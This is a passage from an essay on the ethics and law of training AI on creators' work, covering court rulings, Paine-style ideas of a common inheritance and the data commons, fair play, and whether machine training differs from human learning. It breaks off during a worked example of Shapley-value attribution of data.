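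On the other side, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a real market for training licenses now exists and that losses in it should count. It also wants the judge to give heavy weight to the knowing use of pirated works. The two sides finished filing their arguments in November, and the Authors Guild expects a hearing before the decision (*Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

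In June 2026, the authors who lost to Meta asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges' rulings had already diverged, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the signs so far are mixed. At one hearing, the judge suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later one, she called the company's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A California judge also dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them revise the complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

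### A German court looks for copies

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had brought the suit. ChatGPT had reproduced recognizable lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that storing them in the weights was itself a form of copying. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the output. The court ruled without weighing the harm to anyone's market.

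German law has specific exceptions to copyright rather than a general fair use rule. One exception lets people copy works to analyze them with a computer. The judges thought this could cover copying lyrics into a dataset but not keeping them in the model. A week earlier, the British court had ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights didn't infringe copyright, but that model hadn't stored Getty's pictures.

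The Munich ruling protects creators whose words a model can repeat, and they will usually be famous. If copyright is meant to encourage new work, this is almost backward, because the writers of Germany's best-known songs probably need the least encouragement. The ruling makes more sense if songwriters have a right to control their words, whatever effect this has on how many songs people write.

### Legal rights and moral claims

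An American judge who finds that training is fair use has decided that existing copyright law doesn't forbid it, but not whether a novelist deserved payment or whether the developer should have asked her permission. *Kadrey* also leaves open whether training discourages writing, since the authors lost partly for lack of evidence.

A developer's loss in court doesn't prove that creators have moral claims. Thomson Reuters won against Ross, but its editors wrote the headnotes as part of their jobs, and the ruling gives them nothing. People who hold the incentive view also have a reason to look beyond court rulings, because they want to know which law would work best, and judges have to apply the one Congress passed.

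### What the four creators can claim

The novelist is not owed payment for existing models trained on her published book, though the developer should have bought a copy. She may have a claim to payment for future work if AI competition would otherwise stop her from writing books that readers still want. She would be asking the public for a better rule, and the developer would owe her nothing until lawmakers adopted one. A veto over training would be harder to defend, because she could withhold a useful input even when payment was enough to keep her writing.

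Volunteers write encyclopedia articles without pay, so paying them might make no difference. But they may stop if nobody visits the pages or knows that they helped. Links and credit could keep them writing, and if so, the public has a good reason to require chatbots to provide both.

On the incentive view, the casual poster has no claim over her comments on other people's videos, because she would write them whether or not companies trained on them. She might stop posting photos of her children if she thought a model would learn from them, but the public loses little if she sends them to her friends privately instead. The incentive view therefore gives her much less than she would get from the idea that the photos are part of her life.

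The annotator's wage was his incentive, and it was enough to get him to do the work. On the incentive view, he would have a claim to more only if low pay drove away people whose judgment was needed to train the models. If his employer could easily replace him, he would have no claim to more, however badly it paid him.

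## Knowledge as a common inheritance

Arguments from labor, desert and authorship all tie a claim to the person who made a particular work. Another argument starts from knowledge that no living person made. A model that can explain calculus, write a sonnet and repair a computer program depends on centuries of work by people who are mostly dead and whose names nobody recorded. If that work creates a debt today, it is owed to everyone who inherits the work, including people who have never posted a word online.

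### From land to knowledge

The idea began with land. Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, starts from the premise that the uncultivated earth belonged to everyone. Farming made land perhaps ten times as valuable, and since nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, farmers ended up owning both. Paine thought they had a right only to the improvement, so every landowner owed the community a "ground-rent" for the soil. He proposed taking at least a tenth of each estate when its owner died and using the money to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year after 50. Rich and poor would get the same, because the payments were compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity.

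Ground-rent makes sense because a family that fences a field keeps everyone else out of it. But Paine also wanted to tax money and goods, which required a different reason. He argued that a man with a whole continent but no society could never become rich. Whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living among others, so they owe some of it back to society, even if they haven't shut anyone out.

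The economist Herbert Simon, who helped found artificial intelligence, tried to put a number on that debt. He compared the incomes of rich and poor countries and attributed very little of the gap to laziness and most of it to what he called social capital, which is chiefly stored knowledge, including knowledge of how to run organizations and governments. He guessed that social capital produces at least 90% of income in a rich country and that all its members own it jointly. He could therefore see a moral case for a 90% income tax, though he thought 70% would do, which would leave taxpayers with three times what he thought they had earned. Half of the revenue would pay for every government program, and the rest would give each American about $8,000 a year.

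Much of today's productivity seems to come from inherited knowledge. In *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from their 2008 book, Alperovitz and Daly note that Americans produce about fifteen times as much per hour as they did in 1870, although they are probably no cleverer or more diligent. The economist Robert Solow calculated that nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 came from technical change, broadly defined. An engineer today may have the same talent and schooling as one a century ago, but she can use another hundred years of solutions to design problems. Alperovitz and Daly call this knowledge an unearned gift of the past and ask why a few people should collect most of the proceeds.

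Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, replies that they undervalue individual thinking and are confused about causality and gifts. The point about causality is serious. Suppose that 90% of a country's output would vanish if its people forgot everything they had inherited. All of it would also vanish if everyone stopped working. By that method, inheritance accounts for 90% of the output and today's workers for 100%, so the method can't be used to divide it. The figures show that we depend enormously on the past, but not what tax rate is fair.

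The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of an unconditional basic income, thinks that opportunities, such as the chance to hold a very well-paid job, fall to people in morally arbitrary ways. He therefore sees a tax on high earnings as a fee for using a lucky opportunity. On his view, everyone has a right to share in the proceeds as a member of the community, whatever they contributed and whether or not they are poor, so there is no need to divide credit among contributors. AI developers have clearly benefited from this kind of luck, because they started work when chips had become fast enough and the web was full of good writing that nobody was guarding.

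### The data commons

The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, applies the inheritance argument to training data. He thinks a licensing scheme could work for artists such as Greg Rutkowski, and notes that Adobe has paid people for short videos of themselves walking or opening a door. Licensing works less well for everyone else, because one person's data is worth almost nothing until a company combines it with the data of millions of others. People who sign up with firms that help them sell their data usually earn between $5 and $15 a month.

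Contracts don't solve the problem either. Economists call a contract complete if it settles in advance what each side must do in every possible situation, and Stack Overflow's terms with its users fell short of that. Programmers began answering each other's questions on the site in 2008, when hardly any of them had heard of training data. After the company sold AI developers access to the answers, it responded to complaints by pointing to a clause in its terms that made users' posts its property. Users had agreed to the clause, but they couldn't have known that their answers would be used to train AI.

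Furendal concludes that we should think of data as a digital commons rather than as billions of tiny private holdings. Models are trained on nearly all the human culture that anyone has digitized, and the algorithms that process it also build on earlier people's work. Developers who turn this into private wealth are enclosing a commons, so they owe compensation, as Paine argued landowners did. A person's share doesn't depend on having written anything. Furendal admits that a tax or a basic income could pay this debt while the companies stay in private hands, so his case for public ownership relies more on worries about democracy.

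The low value of individual data is a reason for contributors to bargain as a group, but it doesn't by itself make the combined data public property. A dairy farmer's milk may be worth little until a cooperative combines it with her neighbors' milk to make cheese, yet the cheese belongs to the farmers. To include people who contributed nothing, Furendal needs the argument that contributors got most of what they wrote from the common stock of knowledge.

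### Fences and rivers

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (October 2026), the astrophysicist Williams describes the original enclosure of common land. In preindustrial England a lord usually owned the commons, but villagers had rights to farm there, graze animals and gather firewood. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners fenced off the commons and took most of the land for themselves. Many villagers eventually left for the factories. Williams grants that the old life was desperately poor and that some communities agreed to enclosure, hoping to gain from it, but still calls enclosure theft.

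Enclosure left villagers with nowhere to graze their cows. Training AI does not take away a shared resource in this way, and Williams concedes that in a narrow sense AI leaves existing commons untouched. Furendal considers the same objection by comparing an AI developer to a company that builds a hydroelectric plant on a river. The company owns the electricity, but the water flows on, and anyone else may build a plant downstream.

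On this view, a developer owes no ground-rent, because Paine's rent was for people who kept others off the land. Furendal answers that nobody will again be able to draw on the digital commons as easily as AI developers have. He says the leading companies have already used most of the good human writing online, and the web is now filling with machine-made text, which may make models trained on it worse. Chatbots are also taking readers from news sites. The writing from before about 2022 will remain, but he expects people to add much less to the commons.

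### Whether the water is going bad

Furendal's prediction relies partly on model collapse, the tendency of models to get worse when developers train them on other models' output. Suppose a model mentions a rare bird on one page in a thousand. If it writes 500 pages, there is about a 61% chance that none of them mentions the bird (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If none does, a new model trained only on those pages could not learn that the bird exists. Over several generations, rare things disappear and the output becomes more uniform.

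Later research suggests his prediction was too strong. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably collapse, often within a few generations, but that developers can limit collapse by keeping real data in the mix. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that collapse follows when synthetic data completely replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. In the bird example, one surviving page by a birdwatcher might be enough.

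Other results are less comforting. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites findings on both sides and suggests that developers may need fresh human data in every round. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it performs much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition and still be better than the one before it. In practice, developers choose their synthetic text carefully and often base it on human documents, as the Olmo 3 team did, and models have kept improving.

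So human writing is still valuable, and developers probably can't do without it. But this doesn't show that the early companies shut anyone out, because latecomers can still copy the writing from before 2022, for example from Common Crawl. Price keeps most people from building a model, just as it keeps them from building a power plant. Furendal cites estimates of about $900 to train Google's first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and $190 million to train its Gemini Ultra in 2023. The early companies' copying of the web didn't cause that increase.

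His point about what people will write in future is much stronger, as the fall in activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release suggests. If AI drives away the people who maintain the stock of shared knowledge, everyone who relies on it loses, even though training uses up none of the existing work. This harm is closer to pollution than to enclosure, so a developer that damages the commons should pay to keep it supplied rather than hand over a share of its profits. That might cost the developer far less, or more.

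Stack Overflow's deal with AI developers looks much more like enclosure, since the company charged for answers that volunteers had written for one another. If platforms start closing their archives to everyone who can't pay, they will be enclosing a commons much as landowners once enclosed common land, with AI developers as their customers.

### Doing one's part

Suppose neighbors take turns clearing snow from a shared path, and one of them walks on it every morning but never shovels. His walking leaves the path as clear as before, but most people would say he is taking advantage of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* traces the principle behind this judgment to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who stated it in 1955, and to Rawls, who called it the duty of fair play. When people limit their own freedom in order to maintain a fair and mutually useful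 practice, those who benefit owe it to them to do their part. This duty can apply even when no one loses anything, so the picture of the river doesn't refute it.

Encyclopedias, programming forums and science look like practices of this kind. Williams calls them peer production, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term for many people choosing their own tasks and pooling the results without a boss or market price to direct them. Volunteers made the Linux operating system this way. Such groups need a way to check contributions, as science does with peer review. Many also have rules about how people may use the shared work. For example, anyone may change software released under the GNU General Public License, but whoever distributes the changed version has to release it under the same license. Williams calls AI companies "incomparable defectors" from the commons. They hope for revenues in the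 trillions and have returned a few billion at most, nearly all of it through the Anthropic settlement.

Nozick thought the principle of fair play was mistaken. He imagined that your neighbors find a public address system and take turns broadcasting music and funny stories. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick denied that you have to give up a day, even though you have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nor, he argued, can someone who throws books into people's houses bill them for the books. He concluded that although we all benefit from language and institutions that long-forgotten people created, this leaves us with no "general floating debt" for present society to collect. His conclusion bears directly on the arguments of Simon and of Alperovitz and Daly.

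Heirs can answer that last point, because they claim a share for themselves and not on behalf of the dead. If three sisters inherit a house and one of them moves in, she owes the others rent although none of them built it. But she owes it because they can't all use the house as she does, whereas they could all use the same knowledge. The reply therefore works for land but doesn't answer the point about the river.

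Nozick's examples do much less to help AI developers, because the developers sought out the works they used. The philosopher John Simmons, who doubts that most citizens have a duty to obey the law, still thinks people can acquire duties of fairness by accepting benefits, not merely receiving them. *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation* explains that he means taking them "willingly and knowingly", which a company plainly does when it sends out a crawler. George Klosko doesn't require acceptance. He thinks fairness can bind people who receive goods indispensable to a decent life, provided the goods are worth the burdens of providing them and those burdens are shared fairly.

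It is harder to say what a developer's part is. Wikipedia lets people read it for years without editing, so a company can use the editors' work without cheating them, but it does cheat them if it ignores the conditions they attached, such as naming the source. Scientists expect one another to cite and publish, but drug companies have long read the journals without publishing everything they learned. Fair play therefore supports credit and some sharing of results better than it supports payment. Any debt is to the people who keep up the practice, not to the whole public.

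Developers may also owe something for the burdens their products create. Williams reports that open-source programmers are receiving large amounts of worthless machine-written code and that Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models. More than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles appeared in 2025. Users submit this material, but developers sell them the tools and could help pay for checking it.

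Williams also considers the reply that AI gives back, since it has produced a great deal of advanced new mathematics. Williams compares AI companies to fertilizer sellers, whose product may be very useful but who are out to make a fortune from people who mostly aren't working for profit. This is a weak answer, because a published proof enriches mathematics whatever its maker's motives. The new mathematics reduces what developers owe to mathematicians, but it doesn't help a Wikipedia editor who spends the evening deleting invented citations.

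In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) point out that open sharing can strengthen whoever already has the most money and computing power. They want communities that share data to write rules that return some of the value to the commons. Such rules would remove much of the doubt about what developers owe, at least for data shared from now on.

### If AI owes, who doesn't?

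Bakers, surgeons, car makers and novelists all use knowledge they didn't discover. If inheriting knowledge creates a debt, all of them are in debt.

Simon and Van Parijs would readily accept this, since they wanted to justify taxing everyone with a good income. But on their view, how a developer got its data hardly matters. A company that paid for every sentence would owe tax at the same rate as one that scraped the web. AI developers may owe the most tax, but only because they may have the highest incomes.

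Williams offers a reason to single out the people who wrote the training text. Research by Kandpal and Raffel found that paying people to write that text would cost more than all the other work of building a model, even assuming that writing is extremely cheap. Williams infers that the text accounts for most of a model's value. But something can be expensive to replace even when nobody has a right to charge for it. A farmer who had to replace sunlight with lamps would soon be bankrupt, yet he owes nothing for the sun. It is fair to reply that the text, unlike the sun, was made by people, but that reply returns to what the writers earned by their work and drops the idea that knowledge is a common inheritance.

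Furendal has a more political reason. If AI puts many people out of work, he thinks they will find it more convincing to hear that they are part-owners collecting their share than that the state is taxing companies to help them. He may be right, but that isn't evidence that the debt exists.

It is also unclear who the heirs are. Simon limited his argument to a single country, and Van Parijs speaks of membership in "the relevant community". Yet people all over the world wrote the web. An American fund that paid only Americans would divide a world inheritance among a twentieth of the heirs. Simon thought that rich countries could share with poor ones fairly cheaply by exporting knowledge instead of goods. For AI, that might mean letting anyone download a model's weights, although people without the computers to run it would gain little.

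### The four creators as heirs

A novelist receives the same share as a neighbor who has never written a book, and she owes something herself if her books sell well. The common stock includes her genre but not her sentences, so she keeps whatever claims she has as their author.

The volunteer has the best claim of the four, based on fair play. He and the other editors followed rules for years to keep up an encyclopedia that developers chose to use. The editors can insist that developers give credit as the license requires and help deal with the machine-written text that editors now have to remove. Any money should go to the encyclopedia.

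This is the only theory under which the casual poster could be owed something even if her comments are worth nothing. If there is a general debt, she has a full share in it, though so does her friend who never goes online. But she should be wary of the word "commons". Furendal applies it to the traces people leave online, which include her photos of her children. If those photos belonged to everybody, she would have no more right than anyone else to keep them out of a model.

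The annotator's ratings were paid work for one company, not a contribution to a shared practice, so the principle of fair play gives him no claim. He shares in the inheritance of knowledge like anyone else, but if he lives in Nairobi and the developer pays its taxes in California, a fund modeled on Simon's national plan would pay him nothing.

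## Whether machine training differs morally from human learning

AI developers have a short answer to most of these claims. People learn from one another's work all the time, and nobody sends them a bill for it. A critic writing for the University of Akron describes the companies' position in this way: their models learn much as people do, so they should be free to train on whatever they like without asking or paying. Set out in steps, the argument is:

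1. People may learn from any work they can lawfully see, and they owe its creator nothing for what they learn or for what they later make with it.
2. Training a model on a work is like human learning in every way that matters morally.
3. So a developer may train a model on any work it can lawfully see, and owes the creator nothing for doing so.

The parity argument, that training a machine on a work is morally like a person learning from it, doesn't excuse piracy, since a student who steals a textbook has still committed theft. Judge Alsup accepted a version of the argument in the case against Anthropic, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that authors can't "exclude anyone from using their works for training or learning as such". Readers may have to pay to get a book, but he thought it unthinkable to charge them each time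 they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

The comparison with human learning is a problem for every theory that bases a creator's claim on what other people get from her work. If labor gives an illustrator control over every use of her pictures, students who study them are thieves. If a developer should reward her because it benefited from her effort, so should every painter who improved by copying her. And if her bond with a picture lets her forbid training, it's unclear why it doesn't also let her forbid imitation. Goetze presents this as a dilemma: artists have always drawn on earlier art, so either nearly all art is theft or none of it is, including AI art. The incentive view is less vulnerable, because lawmakers may treat people and machines differently if the public gains from it. The idea of a common inheritance is also less vulnerable, because it implies that human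 learners are in debt too.

### Limits on human learning

The first premise is only roughly true. The US Copyright Office rejects the comparison with human learning, partly because human learning also has limits, as Wührl and colleagues note. R Street Institute's *Copyright, AI Training, and Innovation*, which itself likens training to reading many books, mentions the Office's example that wanting to learn doesn't entitle anyone to copy all the books in a library. Developers' datasets contain copies on that scale.

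A developer can reply that copying is how a computer reads. The blogger giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, makes a related point against a separate "learning right", which would let creators show their work to the public but forbid training on it. Anyone who can view a file also has the means to train on it, giovanh argues, so the law would have to separate two things that are inseparable in practice. But anyone who can hear a concert can also record it, and concert halls still treat listening and recording differently.

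### Speed and scale

A person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 80,000 years to finish Olmo 3's main training mix. Goetze thinks speed and scale are perhaps the most significant difference between image generators and artists. An artist works from a limited number of pictures at a time and makes new ones slowly, while a generator draws on billions at once and produces new ones very quickly. He doubts that royalties would solve the problem, because artists would still lose the chance to earn a living from their craft.

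Reading fast isn't wrong in itself. A student with a perfect memory who finishes a novel every hour owes novelists no more than a slow reader does. But many innocent acts can add up to something people would reasonably forbid. We let people notice things freely partly because each person can notice so little. A neighbor who notices when you leave for work does nothing wrong, but a company that filmed every front door in the city and sold the records would be doing something wrong.

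The freedom to learn from art may depend on a similar limit. Some defenders of image generators accept this but deny that training is theft. They point out that a new illustrator can take only so many commissions, and that older illustrators can learn from her pictures in turn. They compare image generators to invasive plants, which grow in the same soil as native plants but crowd them out.

Judge Chhabria relied on this difference when he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. In the same court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* called the comparison absurd. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for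 Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) disagreed with Chhabria, arguing that AI has so far tended to help people create rather than replace them. That may be true of many users, but evidence about freelance writers and illustrators suggests that some of them have already lost work.

The scale of copying matters mainly because of what a developer does with the copies. Google copied whole books in bulk to build a search index, and a court held that this was fair. *Position* (2026) argues that the index sent readers to the books, while a generative model can produce substitutes for them. If a developer used billions of pictures to build a forgery detector instead of an image generator, it would take no commissions from illustrators. Replacing the people whose work was copied might therefore explain what is wrong, but the amount of copying doesn't.

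The speed and scale of AI don't show that training itself wrongs anyone, since a generator trained only on licensed pictures could replace as many illustrators as one trained without permission. Speed and scale are better reasons for rules about what developers sell. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* nevertheless proposes a new right over training, and justifies it by AI's ability to process vast amounts of information.

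Goetze also thinks that repeatedly ignoring a whole profession's wishes damages its members' self-respect. Someone overlooked once may shrug it off, but that's harder when every large company acts as if their permission didn't matter. This makes the wrong worse if developers should have asked permission, but it can't show that they should have.

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Copyright Office also contrasts the precision of machine training with human learning, in which people keep only imperfect impressions of a work, filtered through their own perspectives. Most models keep very little of most books word for word, so this difference mainly strengthens the case of a few famous authors.

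### Freedom of thought

Another reason to treat human readers differently from machines is that humans have minds. James McIntyre uses this idea in his article *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard summarizes and criticizes the article in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

McIntyre supposes that creators have a broad right over their work, more like a patent than like copyright, so that developers would need permission to train on it. Enforcing such a right against people who learn from the work would be intolerable, but McIntyre argues that people's freedom of thought usually outweighs it. Models have no such freedom, on this argument, because they have no moral status, meaning that nobody can wrong them. The right would therefore restrict developers but usually not students.

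This protects students, but it gives creators nothing unless they already have the broad right. McIntyre doubts that they do, because of what authorship involves, and the objection to turning copyright into a patent is another reason to doubt it.

A developer could add that its customers have freedom of thought even if its model doesn't. A historian who asks a chatbot to compare two accounts of a war, for example, is using it to help her think. But freedom of thought doesn't entitle people to free tools for thinking. Although a government shouldn't forbid her to read about the war, a bookshop may charge her for the books.

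If a future model had moral status, it might also have freedom of thought, and McIntyre's argument would no longer set it apart from a student. That might not help the developer much. Before training starts, the weights are random numbers, so there is no thinker whose freedom the developer could be respecting. Freedom of thought would also belong to the model, not to the developer. An engineer is free to remember every manual she has read, but her employer still has to buy the manuals. Westkamp (2025) warns that treating AI as a holder of rights such as freedom of expression would give developers a convenient argument against any restriction.

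### Signs on the gallery wall

McIntyre prefers a second argument, which doesn't need such a broad right. A gallery may forbid photography and still let visitors study the paintings and go home to imitate them. Similarly, a website's owner may block crawlers that gather training data while letting people browse. Such rules apply to a copying technology, so they don't restrict human learning.

Many site owners already post such a rule in robots.txt, a plain text file of instructions for crawlers. Compliance is voluntary, but *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush*, from the think tank Brookings, reports that most legitimate crawlers complied until recently. *Don't train your model on my novel* found that the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent novels include a similar notice forbidding AI training, though these notices probably have no legal force.

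A notice in a novel is weaker than a sign in a gallery, because visitors accept the gallery's rules in order to get in, whereas a reader has bought the book and taken it home. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) describes an American publisher that printed a notice in a book forbidding anyone to sell it for less than a dollar. The Supreme Court ruled against the publisher in the early twentieth century.

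Bozenhard mainly objects that the argument protects whoever owns the gallery, which is rarely the artist. McIntyre thinks artists can negotiate with owners, but Bozenhard replies that only a few famous artists have the bargaining power. Most illustrators rely on Instagram for their audience and have little leverage over it. Meta, which owns Instagram, trains its models on public posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator in one of those countries has to choose between letting Meta train on her work and giving up her audience on Instagram.

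Some people who want developers to have more freedom also distrust the platforms. The social network X tried to use its terms of service to stop the company Bright Data from collecting public posts. A US court refused to enforce the terms, partly because X didn't own the posts. Perault approves of the ruling and thinks platforms shouldn't make decisions about AI for their users. He would let users state their own preferences, but developers could choose whether to respect them, so the illustrator would be no better protected than before.

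The gallery argument does work for an illustrator who runs her own website, because she is both the artist and the owner and can keep crawlers out without affecting human visitors. It no longer helps her once a fan reposts her drawings on a site that has no rule against crawlers.

### Answering for one's influences

McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, which both people and models do. Chhabria's order gives the example of a model with only one bridge in its training data, the Golden Gate, which would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge whenever someone asked for a bridge. A child who had seen only that bridge might do the same. McIntyre therefore doubts that any difference between how people and models learn is morally important.

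Bozenhard thinks machine training differs morally from human learning because people bear "inspirational responsibility" for what they do with other people's work and a model can't. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, blame a plagiarist for hiding a source, or ask a writer why she borrowed a plot and expect a reason. People can be asked for reasons even for what they read. A friend might ask why you are working through a book of misogynistic jokes, but nobody would demand such reasons from a model. Bozenhard thinks the difference matters because creative communities need this kind of responsibility to maintain credit, originality and trust.

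This doesn't obviously mean that a developer needs permission. A photographer can answer for a photograph even though the camera can't. Likewise, someone who types Greg Rutkowski's name into an image generator can answer for that choice, and the company can answer for its choice of training data. Bozenhard considers a similar reply and says it may spread responsibility so widely that there is too much of it. But hundreds of people work on a film, and we still know to complain to the studio if the plot was stolen. Bozenhard leaves open what property right his idea could support.

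The idea that creative work depends on someone answering for its sources better supports a claim for credit. If that idea is right and a model can't answer for its sources, the developer should do so as far as it can. It could disclose what it trained on, have its chatbot name sources where a careful writer would, and correct quotations the chatbot made up.

### A company with a machine

A company that trains a model on a novel copies the book, runs a program over the copy and owns the resulting weights, which it can duplicate and rent to millions of customers. None of its engineers needs to read the novel. The company's position differs from that of the student the word "learn" brings to mind, who can't sell her education or copy her mind.

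This matters because the freedom to learn protects something people badly need. A child who had to pay for every idea would struggle to become an adult who could work, vote or hold a conversation. A company's interest in a better product is legitimate, but it is more like its interest in cheap electricity than a child's need to learn. Developers pay for electricity, chips and engineers, and the copyright blog Copyhype points out that people object only when creators want to negotiate too.

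Companies use a lot of published work for free. Dictionary makers search novels to see how people use words, then sell the dictionary without paying the novelists. One defender of image generators imagines someone who goes through the Louvre recording the heights, materials and moods of the sculptures, then sells the notes to a sculptor. It would be strange to call that theft. So a company doesn't owe creators money merely because it profited from their work.

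Dictionary makers can say that they leave novelists' customers alone, because nobody buys a dictionary instead of a novel. A developer that uses novels to build a machine for writing fiction can't say that, and it can't rely on a reader's need to learn either. Together, these two differences are a much better reason for payment than speed, scale or profit alone.

The difference between machine training and human learning isn't a good reason to give creators a veto, because the public may gain a great deal from AI models. A government that needs a field for a railway can take it against the farmer's wishes, but it should still pay the farmer. *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI* (2024) similarly argues that a right to research can cover training on protected works, but that commercial developers should pay the people who made them. Judge Chhabria noted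 that a company that loses a fair use case will often have to buy a license rather than stop training.

Paying authors may be difficult. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, but the company then found that individual authors generally held the rights and that no organization could license them collectively. That difficulty doesn't justify paying authors nothing. Meta estimated that its revenue from generative AI over ten years would be at least $460 billion.

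### The freedom to learn with machines

Perault's argument resembles the parity argument but doesn't depend on models learning anything. He argues that people learn with the help of AI and shouldn't lose their freedom to learn because they use a machine. If they can lawfully access information, they should be able to read it, analyze it and build on it. For example, someone who may read an article should also be able to ask a chatbot to summarize it. He accepts that developers shouldn't break through paywalls or sell copies of protected works.

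Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and gains if training data is free. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* records similar arguments from the firm, Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. But it also records support for training without payment from groups that don't sell models, including the Authors Alliance.

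The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) adds that training licenses would do little for working artists, because publishers and studios would take most of the money. It cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who compares giving creators new copyrights to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. That is a reason to pay artists directly. Perault worries more that only large companies could afford licenses. Copyhype answers that waiving licenses for that reason would protect competition at the expense of creators, who didn't cause the problem.

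The argument for a freedom to learn with machines is most convincing when the person using the machine is the one who learns. A student who runs a program over ten thousand newspaper articles to see how reporting on a war changed is learning from the news, only faster. A company that trains a chatbot on the same articles and sells subscriptions isn't trying to learn about the war. Its customers may learn about it, but that puts the company in the position of a textbook publisher, which pays for the photographs it prints but not for facts its authors found in other books.

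A chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis shares facts with the textbooks it was trained on, and a right to block that kind of use would damage education. Freedom to learn is much less at stake when a chatbot writes romance novels for sale.

### What creators can still claim

If training were like human learning, developers would have a learner's duties as well as a learner's freedoms. A student who relies on an encyclopedia article in an essay should cite it, so a chatbot that relies on the volunteer's article should cite it where it can. The volunteer has a claim to credit even if the parity argument succeeds. He has no claim to payment, because he wanted people to learn from his articles for free and the articles don't compete with anything he sells.

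The novelist has a claim to payment if developers use books like hers to sell a substitute for them. None of the differences between people and models entitles her to a share of the company or a general veto. She may still have reason to say the developer should have asked, depending on what authors expect when they publish.

The casual poster can veto training on her family photos without showing that machines differ from people. If a stranger collected photos of thousands of other people's children and studied them for months, parents would be alarmed, even if every photo was public and he sold nothing. People aren't free to learn whatever they like from family pictures, so developers can't claim that freedom by comparing training to human learning.

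What the annotator is owed hardly depends on whether machine training resembles human learning. If the model is a learner, he was one of its teachers, and a teacher who was paid fairly has no claim on what her pupils later earn. If the model is a tool, he helped build it, and fair pay leaves him no further claim in that case either. The comparison with a teacher is imperfect, though, because few teachers have had a pupil who could take over their job everywhere at once.

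## How much of a model can be traced to one creator

A creator who says she deserves a reward for her contribution to a model, or a share of the model's earnings, has to say how large the contribution was. A journalist who wants a chatbot to stop misquoting her doesn't need to know how much her articles improved it. Neither does a novelist asking to be paid the price of a license, since a bookshop charges every customer the same whatever they learn from the book.

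The usual measure is marginal contribution, which is how much worse a model would be without a given piece of data. Researchers calculate it in several ways, which give different answers even when there are only three sources and nobody disputes the facts.

Suppose a developer building a chemistry tutor has two nearly identical textbooks, A and B, and a unique collection of students' questions, C. The tutor is worth 60 if trained on A, B or both, 30 if trained on C alone, and 100 if trained on C plus one or both textbooks. The second textbook never adds anything because it covers the same material as the first.

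### Taking one source away

In the simplest method, leave-one-out, the developer removes one source, retrains the model and measures how much value it loses. Without A, the tutor has B and C and is still worth 100, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Without C, the value falls from 100 to 60, so C scores 40. The three scores add up to 40, and the other 60 is credited to nobody, although it came from the textbooks.

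These scores correctly measure what the developer would lose without each book, but they are a strange way to judge what its author deserves. If B's author withdrew her book, A's score would jump from 0 to 70, though A's author had done no more work. C would still score 40, so the two together would now score 110, more than the whole tutor is worth. Under Becker's labor-desert principle, work that makes no difference to others earns no reward. If leave-one-out measured that difference, two good textbooks would deserve nothing, though either alone would deserve a great deal.

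### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. If the sources arrive one at a time, a source's Shapley value is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
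| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| **Average** | **31.7** | **31.7** | **36.7** |

The general formula for a source *i* among *n* sources is

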